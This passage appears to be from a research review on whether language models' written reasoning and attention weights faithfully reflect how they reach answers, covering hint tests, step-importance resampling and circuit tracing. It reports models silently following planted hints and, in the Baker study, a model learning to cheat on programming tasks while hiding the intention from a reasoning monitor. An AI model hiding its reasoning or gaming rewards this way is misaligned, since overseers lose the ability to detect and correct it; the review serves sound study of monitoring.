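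*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the design to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models changed their answer to match a hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with model size.

These figures depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other language models.

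| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any matching mention, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a passage mentioned a professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds, the keyword search would count it but Claude could reject it. Young did not have people label the cases, so neither column is a gold standard.

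Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, far above the earlier 39%, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible changes to the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) adds that the result depends on where and how a cue appears. Acknowledgement rates, like alignment error rates, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

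Some answers may also match a hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counting only the cases where it gives the suggested wrong answer when the hint is added.

Whether a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on whether one reads its reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 hint-influenced responses. In 55.4%, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that Young's prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short reply need not give reasons.

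Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers that rest on illogical shortcuts presented as sound steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, reviewed its own answers in a separate conversation and flagged all 13 that people had confirmed as illogical. It also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so flagging all 13 is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

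*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between correct answers and faithful reasoning across models and data sets. But unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

### Which steps of the reasoning matter

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a known influence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reader can tell which written steps affected the answer. This is close to asking whether a dark cell in an attention heatmap marks an important word.

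They stopped a model's reasoning at each step, let the model finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V is the probability of that answer before a step and Q the probability after it, the step's importance is

$$A=Q-V.$$

In one geometry problem, two steps began with a suspicion of an error. The first left the probability unchanged. The second, which identified a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

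Only about 2% of the steps in one small model's mathematical reasoning were important. Du and colleagues then trained language models to identify these steps from the text. They scored the models on a measure that combines precision and recall, on which guessing gets about 0.02. The models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct ones. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6. Important steps may be easier to find in responses with wrong answers partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer.

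A step can have a value of zero even if the answer depends on it, because giving the model a copy of a calculation doesn't help if the model would have written the same calculation anyway.

Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a small model's responses to 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue favouring one verdict. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one important step, compared with 15% with it. So in most of the cued responses, no step changed the likely verdict much, even if the reasoning mentioned the cue. Hint tests miss this lack of influence.

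Other tests change the reasoning text or the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the continuation follows them. *Position* (2026) describes changing a factor that was decisive according to the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that developers need only enough information to monitor a model, rather than a full account of every influence. Whether an omission matters then depends on what the monitor is looking for.

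### Circuit tracing and the source of attention

To explain how a language model produces its output, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, broke the model's internal vectors into features, components that often have a recognisable meaning, and mapped how the features influence each other and the output. To make these influences simple to calculate, they held the attention weights fixed at the values the model had computed for the text being studied. Jain and Wallace had also held attention weights fixed when computing their gradients.

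The resulting map can show what information reached the output through attention, but not why the model attended to one position rather than another, which for some outputs is the main thing to explain.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split the dot product behind each attention score into contributions from features. If features with strengths fₐ contribute vectors uₐ to the query, and features with strengths g_b contribute vectors w_b to the key, then, leaving aside what the features fail to capture,

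$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\,(u_a\cdot w_b).$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose a query feature for "a noun comes next" has strength 2, a key feature for "noun" has strength 1.5, and the dot product of their vectors is 0.8. The pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score. This explains the score in terms of features, but the features still need interpreting and testing.

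Attention weights alone do not always distinguish a model's successes from its failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. Averaging over heads could hide differences between them.

### Comparing the cases

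| | Attention in translation | Attention in classifiers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible | Weights on source words for each target word | One set of weights on the document | Sentences before the answer |
| What people took it to show | Which word the model was translating | Which words decided the category | How the model reached its answer |
| Independent standard | Human alignments, changes to weights or source words | Gradients, removed words, changes to weights | Planted hints, repeated sampling, inserted errors |
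| What training its appearance can do | Improve alignment while translation stays the same | Produce different weights with nearly the same predictions | Remove signs of misconduct while the misconduct continues |

A planted hint is a better test of faithfulness than a gold alignment, which tests the model's behaviour only indirectly. The experimenter controls the hint as a cause of that behaviour, but the test covers only that one cause.

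The last row matters most for training models to be more readable. Supervised attention brought the weights closer to the word links humans had marked, but did not make those weights the reason for the translation. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to cheat without revealing the intention. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that flawed rewards can also make reasoning less informative, and lists accidental grading of the reasoning as a further risk.

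Training can instead directly encourage a model's output to depend on its attention weights or written reasoning. Moradi and colleagues did this for attention in translation, and CRoS rewards reasoning that has a causal effect on the answer.

Attention weights differ from written reasoning in that they take part directly in the computation, so a heatmap of one head accurately records one operation. People make mistakes when they infer from it why the model produced a word. Written reasoning is text that the model outputs and then reads as input. Its claims can be false, and a hint in the question can affect the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

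Written reasoning can also store an intermediate result that the model needs later, which no heatmap does. How much the answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the task. In experiments by Du and colleagues, responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one important step, while responses to easier problems did so less often.
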